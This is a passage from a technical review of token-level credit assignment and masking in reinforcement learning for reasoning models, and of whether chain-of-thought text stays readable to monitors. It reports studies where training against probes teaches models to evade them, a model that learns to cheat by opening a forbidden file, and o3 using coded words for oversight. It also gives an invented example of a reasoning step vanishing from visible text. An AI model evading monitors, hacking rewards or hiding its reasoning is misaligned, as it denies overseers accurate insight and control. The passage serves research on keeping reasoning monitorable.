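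The clipping rule also affects entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping updates with a positive advantage lowers entropy, while clipping those with a negative advantage raises it. DAPO clips positive updates once a token's probability ratio exceeds 1.28 and negative updates once it falls below 0.8. Wang and colleagues used these limits both with and without the mask. They also observed that tokens with high ratios tend to have high entropy, so a higher upper limit mainly lets through more updates at uncertain positions. Combining an entropy mask with a tighter upper limit might make the model lose its uncertainty sooner.

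Other methods use the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage as the signal. Clip-Cov, introduced by Cui and colleagues, sets the gradient to zero for a small group of tokens with high covariance. KL-Cov applies a penalty to such tokens instead, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives a configuration with a Clip-Cov ratio of 0.0002, or two tokens in 10,000. Results in verl's *Recipe*, part of the training library's documentation, put the two methods ahead of GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model.

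*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a Clip-Cov run that failed late in training. At step 3,600, the 7B model still solved 60.8% of the MATH500 problems. Only 400 steps later it solved 0.2%, and its accuracy stayed near zero after that. At the same time, the share of responses with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and responses grew until they hit the length limit. In most updates during this period, all responses in a group received the same reward and the covariance mask selected no tokens. When nearly every response fails, advantages are mostly zero, so a signal computed from them can identify few tokens as important.

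In the same comparison, training entropy fell close to zero early on with a method called GTPO, yet the 3B and 7B models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. Models that kept more entropy did not consistently do better. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an entropy signal still separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

### Which positions stay uncertain

The best evidence that the ranking is stable comes from a run in which Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 1,360 steps. They had the final model write 16 responses to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. They then computed the entropy of every position in this text with the base model and with checkpoints from throughout the run, and compared which positions each placed in its top 20%:

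| Training step | Overlap with the base model's top 20% |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.92% |
| 112 | 98.70% |
| 160 | 93.04% |
| 800 | 93.03% |
| 864 | 87.45% |
| 1,360 | 86.67% |

In a response of 1,000 tokens, each model's top 20% contains 200 positions, so an overlap of 86.67% means that about 173 of them are the same. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 20%. Most of the change came in two short periods, between steps 112 and 160 and between steps 800 and 864. Wang and colleagues also found that entropy rose most at positions where the base model was already uncertain and changed little where it was confident.

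This run apparently trained on all tokens. Wang and colleagues call it simply DAPO, the name they otherwise use for their baseline, and don't mention a mask. The overlap therefore shows that ordinary RLVR, with DAPO's clipping, largely preserves the ranking of positions by entropy. A mask would restrict direct updates to the selected positions, so the ranking could change faster or slower.

Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't prove that the signal still measures importance, because the test didn't measure whether choosing a different token at those positions still changed the answer. The test used the same text for every checkpoint, which separates changes in uncertainty from changes in what the model writes.

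### Signals under low-rank fine-tuning

A signal can also fail because training changes the model too little. Many academic and open-source projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. At each adapted layer, the adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to the original weights, which limits its changes to a certain number of directions.

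Lafuente-Mercado argues that when an adapter has only a small effect, token weights based on the model's output probabilities contain little information about what the adapter has learned. A token's surprisal under the adapted model is its surprisal under the base model plus a correction that depends on the size of the adapter's effect. If the correction is small, weights based on surprisal or entropy mostly reflect the base model's values for those quantities.

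Policy divergence, the absolute difference between a token's log-probability under the current model and under the reference model, has a more serious problem. It should show where training has changed the model, but with a small adapter the differences can be tiny everywhere. The program normalises the scores $\alpha_t$ within a response of $T$ tokens, after adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each:

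$$w_t = \frac{\alpha_t+\varepsilon}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}(\alpha_k+\varepsilon)}$$

If three tokens have scores of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ their weights are 0.332, 0.332 and 0.336, which is almost uniform. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so a difference that may be pure noise gives the third token twice the credit of each of the others. Across a long response, the same effect could concentrate most of the credit on a few arbitrary tokens.

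The effective-token ratio helps to detect both failures:

$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}$$

The ratio is 1 for uniform weights. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token response share all the credit equally, it is 0.01. The ratio measures only how concentrated the weights are, so a moderate value doesn't show that the right tokens received the credit.

Lafuente-Mercado's alternative, Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment (ARCA), runs the model with the adapter on and off and measures the distance between the two internal states at each token:

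$$\alpha_t = \lVert h_t^{\text{adapted}} - h_t^{\text{base}}\rVert_2$$

ARCA gives more weight to tokens where the adapter has a larger effect. In a small comparison with Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, its weights were neither uniform nor concentrated on a few tokens, and it performed competitively with the other methods. This is stronger evidence for the claim about how the weights are distributed than for a gain in accuracy. ARCA could reinforce its own choices, because it favours the tokens where earlier training had the most effect.

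The argument is stronger for policy divergence than for entropy. An entropy ranking that mostly reflects the base model can still be useful, and the 86.67% overlap suggests the rankings stay similar even without LoRA. MCPO's gains also came from training only a small set of added parameters. The argument matters mainly for interpreting negative results. If a weighting method does no better than uniform credit under LoRA, the signal may have degenerated, and the result may not apply to full training.

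### When training optimises an internal signal

Experiments with probes show what can happen under stronger pressure. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a property such as toxicity from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Developers can use the probe's output as a training signal, and whether the probe still works afterwards depends on how they use that signal.

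Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of using a probe to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. In the first, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and they used the probe's scores to select the least and most toxic. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in each pair. The probe's scores determined which response to prefer, but no gradient passed through the probe.

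They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random toxic example a higher score than a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Retrained" probes are new ones fitted to the model after training:

| Source of preferences | Share of toxic responses | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.770 |
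| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.992 |

The untrained model gave toxic responses 23% of the time. Preference training reduced this while keeping the probes accurate. Toxicity was harder to detect from activations after training with a text classifier, even though the classifier never used them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish the responses in each pair.

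The second, supervised route trained the model to reproduce toxic comments, with the probe's output as a penalty. The gradient passed through the activations, so training could lower the penalty by changing how the model represented the same text. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Retrained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, nearly or fully closing the gap. This route didn't preserve the original probes as well as the first did, but the decline was small, and each result comes from a single noisy run.

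Fel and colleagues found a much larger difference when they varied only the gradient. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on a number puzzle where the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary GRPO, the cheating rate rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the score. But by update 150, the original probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 with gradients passing through the score, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 without them. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was still present, but in a form the original probe could no longer detect.

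They saw the same pattern when training two chat models to avoid harmful answers. When gradients passed through the original probe, its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one model, it was 0.30, meaning the probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87. When the original probe served only as a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. These comparisons used one run per setting.

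Fel and colleagues trained an image model to classify birds while penalising its reliance on one internal direction that represented the background. That direction stayed fixed during training, and the model learned to represent the background along a different one. In a separate test, they removed linear information about the background from one layer. A new linear probe on that layer scored only 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. So if a probe fails, even a refitted linear one, the information may still be there.

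Fel and colleagues caution that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, even when no gradient passes through the score.

### How far the probe results apply to token weighting

Token weighting normally applies less pressure than either kind of probe training. Its signal is held fixed during each update, so gradients can't flow through it, which is the route that did most damage to the original probes. The signal also isn't part of the reward, so nothing consistently pushes it up or down. Weighting by token entropy creates the least incentive to change the signal. Weighting by attention creates an indirect incentive whose direction changes with the sign of the advantage, and HICRA's bonus comes closest to a reward. The large losses of accuracy seen in probe training are therefore a poor basis for predicting what token weighting would do.

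The milder results are more relevant. The probe in the puzzle experiment lost around a tenth of its accuracy even when no gradients passed through the score. Part of that loss may come from the model changing during reinforcement learning, which token weighting would not prevent. Changes in the model's internal computation can also affect attention signals, even when the text stays the same.

Refitting is also harder for an importance signal than for the probes, which researchers could retrain because they had labelled examples of toxic text and forbidden actions. Token importance has no comparable labels, and the closest substitute, resampling, takes a lot of compute. A developer could still test the signal by resampling from a few dozen high-ranked and low-ranked positions in fixed responses, using the model from before, during and after training. If resampling at high-ranked positions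 no longer changed the answer more often than at low-ranked ones, the signal would have stopped working, even if accuracy was still rising.

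## How updates to chosen tokens change the tokens left out

An entropy mask gives no gradient to about 80% of the tokens in a response. This suggests a hopeful argument about legibility: if training never acts on most of the text, most of the text should stay as readable as it was. The argument depends on three premises:

- The tokens left out do much of the work of keeping the text readable.
- Training at the selected positions doesn't change what the rest of the text is about.
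- A token that gets no gradient keeps the same probability after the same preceding text.

The masked tokens plausibly matter for readability, because a sentence with wrong digits or word endings is hard to follow. Training at forks changes what the rest of the text is about. If the model learns to write "so the answer is" where it used to write "let me check", the check disappears, although no token in it received an update. A reader could still follow the new text if the model kept using words as before. That requires untrained tokens to keep their probabilities, which is doubtful because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so an update at one token can change the probabilities of others.

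### How much of the update a mask removes

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, derived a formula for how one update changes the log-probability of a token $j$. (They are a different team from the one that proposed the entropy bonus.) With a mask factor $w$ added for each token, it becomes:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(w_jA_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{k\neq j}w_kA_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big)$$

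Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $A$ is the advantage, and $g$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the parameters. The first term is the effect of token $j$'s own update, and the sum is the effect of the updates from all other tokens. Masking token $j$ sets $w_j$ to 0, which removes the first term but leaves the sum. Its log-probability would then stay the same only if its gradient were perpendicular to the combined gradient of the trained tokens.

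The tokens that an entropy mask drops also tend to have small gradients. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions about the network, the size of a token's gradient at every layer lies between two bounds proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Suppose 80 confident tokens have an average probability of 0.98 and 20 uncertain ones have an average of 0.5. If each token's gradient size is taken to be $1-p$, the confident tokens contribute 1.6 and the uncertain ones 10, so masking the confident tokens removes only about 14% of the total. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same imbalance in a real DAPO step, where rare low-probability tokens accounted for most of the gradient.

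Yang and colleagues tested the effect on untrained tokens using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. When they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the changes across all tokens closely resembled those from a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 received no gradient in this update, yet they changed more than when the researchers trained on them alone. These results are averages over ten batches.

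Training on the confident tokens may therefore help keep their probabilities high. One of Yang and colleagues' methods updates the model on low-probability tokens first, then on high-probability tokens. If the first stage has lowered the probability of a confident token in a successful response, that token has a larger gradient in the second stage, which pushes its probability back up. This order beat ordinary GRPO on the puzzles. The reverse order did worse than GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch. Masking the high-probability tokens also reduced performance substantially. An entropy mask has no second stage either, so removing this source of change to the confident tokens also removes the correction.

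The imbalance depends on how often the developer reuses each set of responses. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) notes that Yang and colleagues made 2 updates per set, while Wang and colleagues, who introduced the forking-token mask, made 16. With more updates, the probability ratios of unlikely tokens spread out, so clipping removes more of these tokens, until the confident tokens dominate the gradient. The original mask may therefore have removed more of the update than in the example above.

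The same paper also reports failing to reproduce the mask's gain on text mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B and 2 updates, the mask averaged 35.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.7% for DAPO. With 16 updates, the mask averaged 35.0% and DAPO 36.0%. The original gain on an 8B model was only half a point, so the two results are not far apart at 16 updates.

### Token coupling

To find out which tokens affect each other, Cheng and colleagues approximated each gradient by its part in the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state $h$ into scores for the vocabulary. The interaction between two tokens then splits into two factors:

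$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\approx\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,\phi_{j,k}, \qquad \phi_{j,k}\approx(1-p_j)(1-p_k)\ \text{ if both are the same token}$$

The first factor is large when the model is in a similar internal state at both positions. The second, $\phi$, is large when the same token appears at both and the model was unsure of it each time. It is a little higher if the positions share other likely options. For two different tokens, $\phi$ is usually close to zero, except when both positions offer the same choice. If the model is evenly split between "so" and "but" at both, and writes "so" at one and "but" at the other, $\phi$ is -0.5, so rewarding the "so" makes the "but" less likely.

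Cheng and colleagues call this interaction token coupling. They tested it by comparing an update on the whole batch with the same update when a chosen set of tokens was left out of the loss. If a different token, the candidate, had a higher log-probability after the full update than after the partial one, the omitted tokens had boosted it. They used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 because the first step of Adam, the usual optimiser, depends almost entirely on the sign of the gradient and would hide differences in its size.

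Omitting random tokens had no consistent effect and boosted the candidate about 50% of the time. Omitting uncertain occurrences of the candidate's own word boosted it 75% of the time, and the average boost to its log-probability was 0.031, a relative increase in probability of about 3%. The effects were much weaker when the omitted tokens were uncertain but were different words, or were the same word but not uncertain. Training only the output layer gave almost the same results, with the candidate boosted 74% of the time.

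This is good evidence that updates spread between occurrences of a word, but the size of the boost is specific to an artificial setting. Changes to the output layer also only partly predict the effect of updating the whole model. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two, only about 70% of tokens moved in the same direction. Updates to the deeper layers probably connect tokens that the same-word rule would treat as unrelated.

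Coupling also seems to matter in ordinary training. In a normal GRPO step, the probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their own advantage, and the proportions rising and falling were similar in successful and failed responses. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers trained on successes alone. Their cancellation hypothesis is that updates to shared words cancel throughout the responses, as described earlier for shared opening phrases, leaving a net push on words more typical of successes.

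They then changed only how the training program grouped responses, putting all the responses to a question in the same update so that their effects could cancel. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 50.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.8% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The larger gain is less informative because that model's baseline run collapsed.

### What coupling predicts for "wait"

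"Wait" is a frequent forking word, so an entropy mask often trains on it. Suppose the model writes "wait" at a selected position, where the word has a probability of 0.3. At another position, "wait" has a probability of 0.1 and carrying on has a probability of 0.9, and the model happens to write "wait". The entropy there is 0.33 nats, well below the 0.672 threshold, so the mask excludes the token. The coupling between the two occurrences is still strong, at about 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, compared with about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the excluded token's own update. If the internal states were alike, two trained occurrences with the same advantage would push the excluded "wait" harder than its own gradient would have.

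Whether the word becomes more or less likely depends on which responses it appears in. In the earlier group of one correct response and three wrong ones, the advantage is 1.73 for the correct response and -0.58 for each wrong one. If every response contains two similar uses of "wait", the updates roughly cancel. If the correct response contains four and the wrong ones two each, the advantages sum to about 4 × 1.73 - 6 × 0.58 = 3.4, and "wait" becomes more likely at similar uncertain positions, whether or not the mask selected them.

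Suppose "wait" originally signalled that the model was about to revise a step. If training reinforces the word at forks where revision helps, coupling could also make it more common where nothing needs revising, and so less useful to a reader. The text would remain legible, but a monitor that treated "wait" as a sign of doubt would raise more false alarms. This is a prediction from the formula, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

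The formula gives much weaker coupling for tokens that the model is almost certain about. If a digit has a probability of 0.999, its coupling with an uncertain occurrence of the same digit is at most about 0.001, hundreds of times weaker than in the "wait" example. About half of the positions that Wang and colleagues measured were nearly certain, and another 29% or so fell between those and the threshold. The positions in this middle group also get no gradient under the mask, but many are uncertain enough for coupling to affect them.

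The experiment by Yang and colleagues doesn't settle how safe the nearly certain half is. Their high-probability group included every token with a probability above 0.75, so some of the movement they saw may have come from tokens the model was still unsure about.

### Masking the reasoning and training the answer

A developer can also mask a whole span of text. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did this while training Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and had the model argue each one from five ethical viewpoints. The model wrote eight responses per prompt, each with a thinking section and a visible answer, then judged them itself by comparing them in pairs. Responses judged to argue better earned a higher reward.

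In the main run, the gradient from this reward reached only the answer tokens. A second run trained on the thinking tokens too. The table shows how the text changed during training:

| Measure | Thinking masked | Thinking trained |
|---|---|---|
| Length of thinking | -32% | +47% |
| Length of answer | +38% | +17% |
| Word overlap between thinking and answer | -35% | +4% |

The masked thinking shrank from 392 words to 265, and the answers repeated less of it. A penalty for moving away from the original model still applied to the thinking tokens, but it would tend to limit such changes. So the changes presumably came from training on the answers, either through the shared weights or because the answers changed.

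Each setting had one run, so chance may account for part of the difference. The second run also applied a length penalty to the thinking, so the runs differed in more than the mask. Shorter thinking followed by a longer answer could by itself reduce word overlap, depending on how overlap is measured.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that word overlap is not the same as faithfulness. Thinking that concludes "the letter is forged" fully supports the answer "do not trust this document", although the two share no words. An answer could also closely repeat its thinking even if something else determined both. They are concerned that masking may separate the stated justification from the verdict, and the overlap result is a reason to test for this but does not demonstrate it.

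Another change, easier to relate to behaviour, is that the length of the masked model's thinking came to predict whether it accepted the user's framing. On posts asking for personal advice, the odds of acceptance were 1.48 times as high for each extra 100 words of thinking (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.57). This link appeared even though the reward never acted on the thinking directly, and neither the original model nor the one trained on its thinking showed it. Training on the thinking had a different drawback, since that model accepted the user's framing 5.8 percentage points more often than the masked one.

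### Feedback spillover

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say the fall in overlap is consistent with feedback spillover, in which a reward aimed at a model's output also changes its reasoning. They cite Drori and colleagues' *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) for both this idea and the practice of masking the thinking tokens.

Suppose a developer penalises answers that mention a forbidden shortcut. The penalty can affect the reasoning in two ways:

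1. **Through the text.** Responses whose reasoning never mentions the shortcut are more likely to end in an answer that doesn't mention it. They earn higher rewards, and ordinary training reinforces every token in them, including the reasoning.
2. **Through the weights.** Making the word "shortcut" less likely in answers can also make it less likely in the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

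Masking the reasoning blocks the effect through the text, because the reward no longer reinforces reasoning tokens, but it does not block the effect through the weights. Token coupling suggests the effect through the weights should be strongest for words that appear in both spans at uncertain positions.

The moral argumentation runs could be used to check this. The reward strongly favoured "must" and "should", which became much more common. Counting these words separately in the masked thinking, before and after training, would show whether the preference had spread. A fall in total overlap can't show that, because it could happen whether or not the preference had spread.

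### Masking the answer and training the reasoning

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), is meant for problems whose correct answers are unknown. It gives a response more reward when its final answer is more common among the answers to the same question. It also masks the final answer, so the reward trains only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer.

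When Ye and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for agreeing with the majority answer, without using the mask, it ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems for which "1" was correct, while the average reward rose from 1.35 to almost its maximum of 2. They attribute this largely to the shared weights, because reinforcing "1" on one problem also makes it more likely on others, where it can then become the majority answer.

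Masking the answer prevented the collapse. When Ye and colleagues instead gave the answer tokens a quarter of their normal weight, training was about as stable as with the full mask. At half the normal weight, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. A token weight doesn't have to be zero to prevent a harmful feedback loop, but the safe level has to be found by experiment.

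The paper measured how far the model moved from its original probabilities in each part of the response. With majority voting, the change in answer tokens rose sharply, while the change in reasoning tokens grew much more slowly. With OM-GRPO, both changes stayed low. This is the best evidence here that a mask can isolate part of a response. It isn't entirely clear how much of this the mask achieved, because the paper's main formula keeps a penalty on changes to all tokens, while its proof removes that penalty from the answer.

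The answers still improved, because they depend on the reasoning. Ye and colleagues describe the remaining route as running from the parameters to the reasoning, the model's internal state, and then the answer. They argue that masking eliminates the direct route from the parameters to the answer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the mask removes direct reinforcement of the answer tokens, but training still changes the parameters that compute an answer from any given reasoning.

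An evaluation of 2025 AIME responses suggests that the reasoning also became more useful. The reasoning supported the answer in 80% of responses with OM-GRPO and 50% with majority voting, and the share of responses rated correct was 89% with OM-GRPO and 78% with majority voting. But majority voting is prone to collapse, so the comparison doesn't show that masking the answer improves reasoning when the reward comes from a reliable check, as in ordinary RLVR.

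### What a mask can isolate

A mask can stop a reward from directly reinforcing particular tokens. This helps most when the harmful shortcut is in a short span that a program can identify, such as a boxed answer. The moral argumentation runs were harder because the thinking and the answer were both long prose on the same subject, with many opportunities for one to affect the other.

The forking-token mask is harder still to use as protection. It selects scattered positions within the reasoning, so trained and untrained tokens often appear in the same sentence and even the same word. The selection also changes from batch to batch. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate parameters would prevent updates to one from changing the other through shared weights, but doing the same for alternate words in a sentence would require running two models side by side.

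Coupling therefore undermines the claim that masked text is safe, but it doesn't show that the text becomes illegible. The nearly certain half may change very little, and changes elsewhere may be harmless. A developer could measure these changes by recalculating the probability of every excluded token in responses written before training, using one model trained with the mask and one trained without it. Because the text is fixed, any difference would come from the weights. If the probabilities of the excluded tokens changed as much with the mask as without it, the mask would not have protected them.

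## Which tokens carry the reasoning after training

Comparing a model's text before and after training shows which words have changed, but not whether an unchanged word now serves a different function. For example, a word may come to mark the result of a calculation that the model no longer writes down. Detecting such a change takes an experiment on the model.

### Where training changes the wording

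In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with versions trained by GRPO or PPO. One base model had a version of each kind, which made four pairs. Each base model answered MATH-500 problems, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the trained model would have chosen after the same text. The choices differed at 1.0% to 2.3% of positions in three pairs and at 4.1% in the fourth.

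The changes were mostly at uncertain positions, where the base model's entropy averaged 8 to 13 times its value elsewhere. Training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At least 97% of the tokens that replaced the base model's top token were among its five most likely, and a typical one ranked second.

This count understates how much the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the base model gives "so" a probability of 0.55 and "but" 0.45, and the trained model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. "So" is still the most likely token, so the position counts as unchanged, even though "but" has dropped from nearly half of all samples to one in twenty. The count also covers only text that the base model wrote, so it misses anything the trained model adds, such as the longer responses seen with entropy masks.

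Akgül and colleagues then had the base model write a response but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which was almost guaranteed because the result is the response the trained model would have written. A more informative version substituted only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats. It changed 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs, came close for another and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from choices at positions where the base model was uncertain.

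They also built a training method on this result, ReasonMaxxer, which resembles an entropy mask but also penalises changes in the model's probabilities at excluded positions. Trained this way on 50 problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% and 48.5% for two versions trained by full reinforcement learning. The penalty counteracts the spread of updates to excluded positions, but the evaluation covered only accuracy and cost.

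### A wider count on the trained model's own text

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made the comparison on text written by the trained models. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are the same and at most 0.69 nats. Reversing a 70/30 preference between two tokens gives 0.08 nats, and reversing an 80/20 one gives 0.19. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that limits changes fairly strictly, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. With DAPO, which allows larger changes, it was close to zero at more than 83%.

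SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed some confident ones. A comparison of clipping limits suggests that DAPO's higher upper limit was partly responsible. The forking-token mask builds on DAPO and uses the same higher limit, so the claim that training alters only uncertain choices may be less accurate for the mask than for ordinary GRPO.

Meng and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by mixing the two models. They had one model write most of a response and drew tokens from the other at positions where the divergence was high. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token:

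| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Average number of swaps | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |

Replacing fewer than 30 tokens per response with the base model's choices removed the entire benefit of SimpleRL. Most of the substitutes were plausible in context, and some would seem interchangeable with the original to a human reader, but they still led the response to a different answer.

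### Changed words and changed function

These results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which of several readable continuations the model chooses. Where the text could continue in different ways, the trained model usually chooses a continuation to which the base model already gave a reasonable probability, and the base model learned these probabilities largely from human writing. Numerals, operators and other structural parts of the mathematics hardly change. In a comparison by Meng and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given text, changed many more token positions than reinforcement learning did.

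But the results don't establish that the words still play the same role in the reasoning. Both studies compare next-token predictions, and a single changed prediction can remove a deciding step from the text. If the model used to write a check after "But" and now writes the conclusion there, the comparison shows only one changed position, even though a whole line of reasoning is missing.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Reinforcement learning barely changed the embeddings, while supervised fine-tuning and distillation shifted them noticeably. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement in reasoning to changes in how information flows through the higher layers. If so, tokens enter the network much as before,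 but later layers may use them differently. The embedding evidence supports this reading only loosely, because it comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

OpenAI's o3 provides more direct evidence. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ordinary words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight or grading as reinforcement learning went on, and that finding these uses took extensive manual review.

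Even when the words keep their meaning, a step's wording is a poor guide to its function. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled 50 continuations from each point in a response to estimate how much each step changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and proposed looking for a mistake. One left the chance unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a sign error in the position of a point.

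The two sentences differ slightly, since the decisive one names the point and the other mentions only the problem setup. But language models asked to pick out the decisive steps did only somewhat better than a simple baseline, and fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. A model trained for the task did much better on responses with wrong answers, but still fell well short of that limit on correct ones. A monitor may therefore understand every sentence of a correct solution without being able to tell which ones the answer depended on.

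Many responses may have no single deciding step. In 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode on, the model's chance of reaching the right answer was above 50% from the first step to the last. With thinking mode off, the figure was 24%. These estimates come from letting the model write the rest of its reasoning from each step, so a high chance at the first step doesn't mean that the model could have answered correctly at the start or that the text was unnecessary.

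### A trace that stays readable

The following invented example shows how credit on connectives could move a deciding step out of the text. A ticket costs $40, members pay 25% less except on Saturdays, and Ana, a member, goes on the 14th of a month that begins on a Sunday. Before training, the model might write:

> A member pays 25% less, which is $30. But the 15th is a Sunday, so the 14th is a Saturday and there is no discount. Ana pays $40.

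After training, it might write:

> A member pays 25% less, which is $30. But Ana pays full price here. She pays $40.

Both versions are easy to read. A monitor can check the date in the first, while the "But" in the second marks the result of a check that the text doesn't contain.

Suppose the training problems are evenly split between Saturdays and weekdays, and the untrained model is equally likely to write "But" or "So" for both. After "But", it works out the date in writing and gets the right answer 90% of the time. After "So", it applies the discount immediately, which is always wrong on a Saturday and always right on a weekday.

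1. **Saturday problems.** The success rate is 90% after "But" and 0% after "So". Under the earlier formula for two options, with the advantages that GRPO would assign, one average update raises the score of "But" by about $0.45\eta$.
2. **Weekday problems.** The success rate is 90% after "But" and 100% after "So". The score of "But" falls by about $0.11\eta$.
3. **The connective.** If the model's internal state at this position already reflects the day of the week, training can make "But" common on Saturdays and rare on weekdays. At 95% and 5%, the choice of word carries 0.49 nats of information about the date, out of a possible 0.69. Before training it carried none.
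4. **The words after "But".** On Saturday problems, where "But" now mostly appears, stating the full price always succeeds, while the written working fails one time in ten. Training therefore favours leaving it out. The rare weekday problems with a "But" push the other way.

An entropy mask would train on both choices while they remained uncertain. It would give almost no gradient to the words and digits of the date calculation. Those tokens disappear because the model stops taking the path that leads to them. Ordinary GRPO pushes both choices in the same directions as masked training would, but the mask removes most other updates, so these choices make up a larger share of the training signal.

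The example works only if the model can find the day of the week without writing it down. A long series of dependent steps would still have to pass through the text, for the reason Korbak and colleagues give. No experiment has shown a connective taking over a step in this way.

A developer could test whether the trained model treats the word "But" as a sign that there is no discount by forcing the model to write "But" on a weekday problem. The untrained model would check the date and usually answer $30. If the trained model relies on the word, it would answer $40. If forcing the word made no difference, the trained model would be keeping the date in its internal state, and the deciding step would not appear in the text.

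### Measuring the shift in models that read images

The fullest measurement of movement so far comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with ordinary GRPO for 200 steps on two separate tasks. VIRL contains visual reasoning problems with answers that a program can check, which makes it the closer match to RLVR. SPA-VL contains requests that may be harmful, and another language model scores the safety of each response from 0 to 1.

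GPT-4o sorted the tokens in the chain of thought into three classes:

- **Grounded** tokens refer to something visible in the image, such as "the red circle in the upper-left".
- **Entity** tokens state facts or concepts from the subject, such as "Newton's second law".
- **Template** tokens belong to phrases that would fit almost any problem, such as an instruction to identify the subject of the question.

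On a sample checked by people, the labels agreed with human judgement 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the class.

**The attention ratio.** The researchers measured attention at the last token before the final answer. $S$ is the attention that a head gives to each class, and $p$ is the class's share of the tokens:

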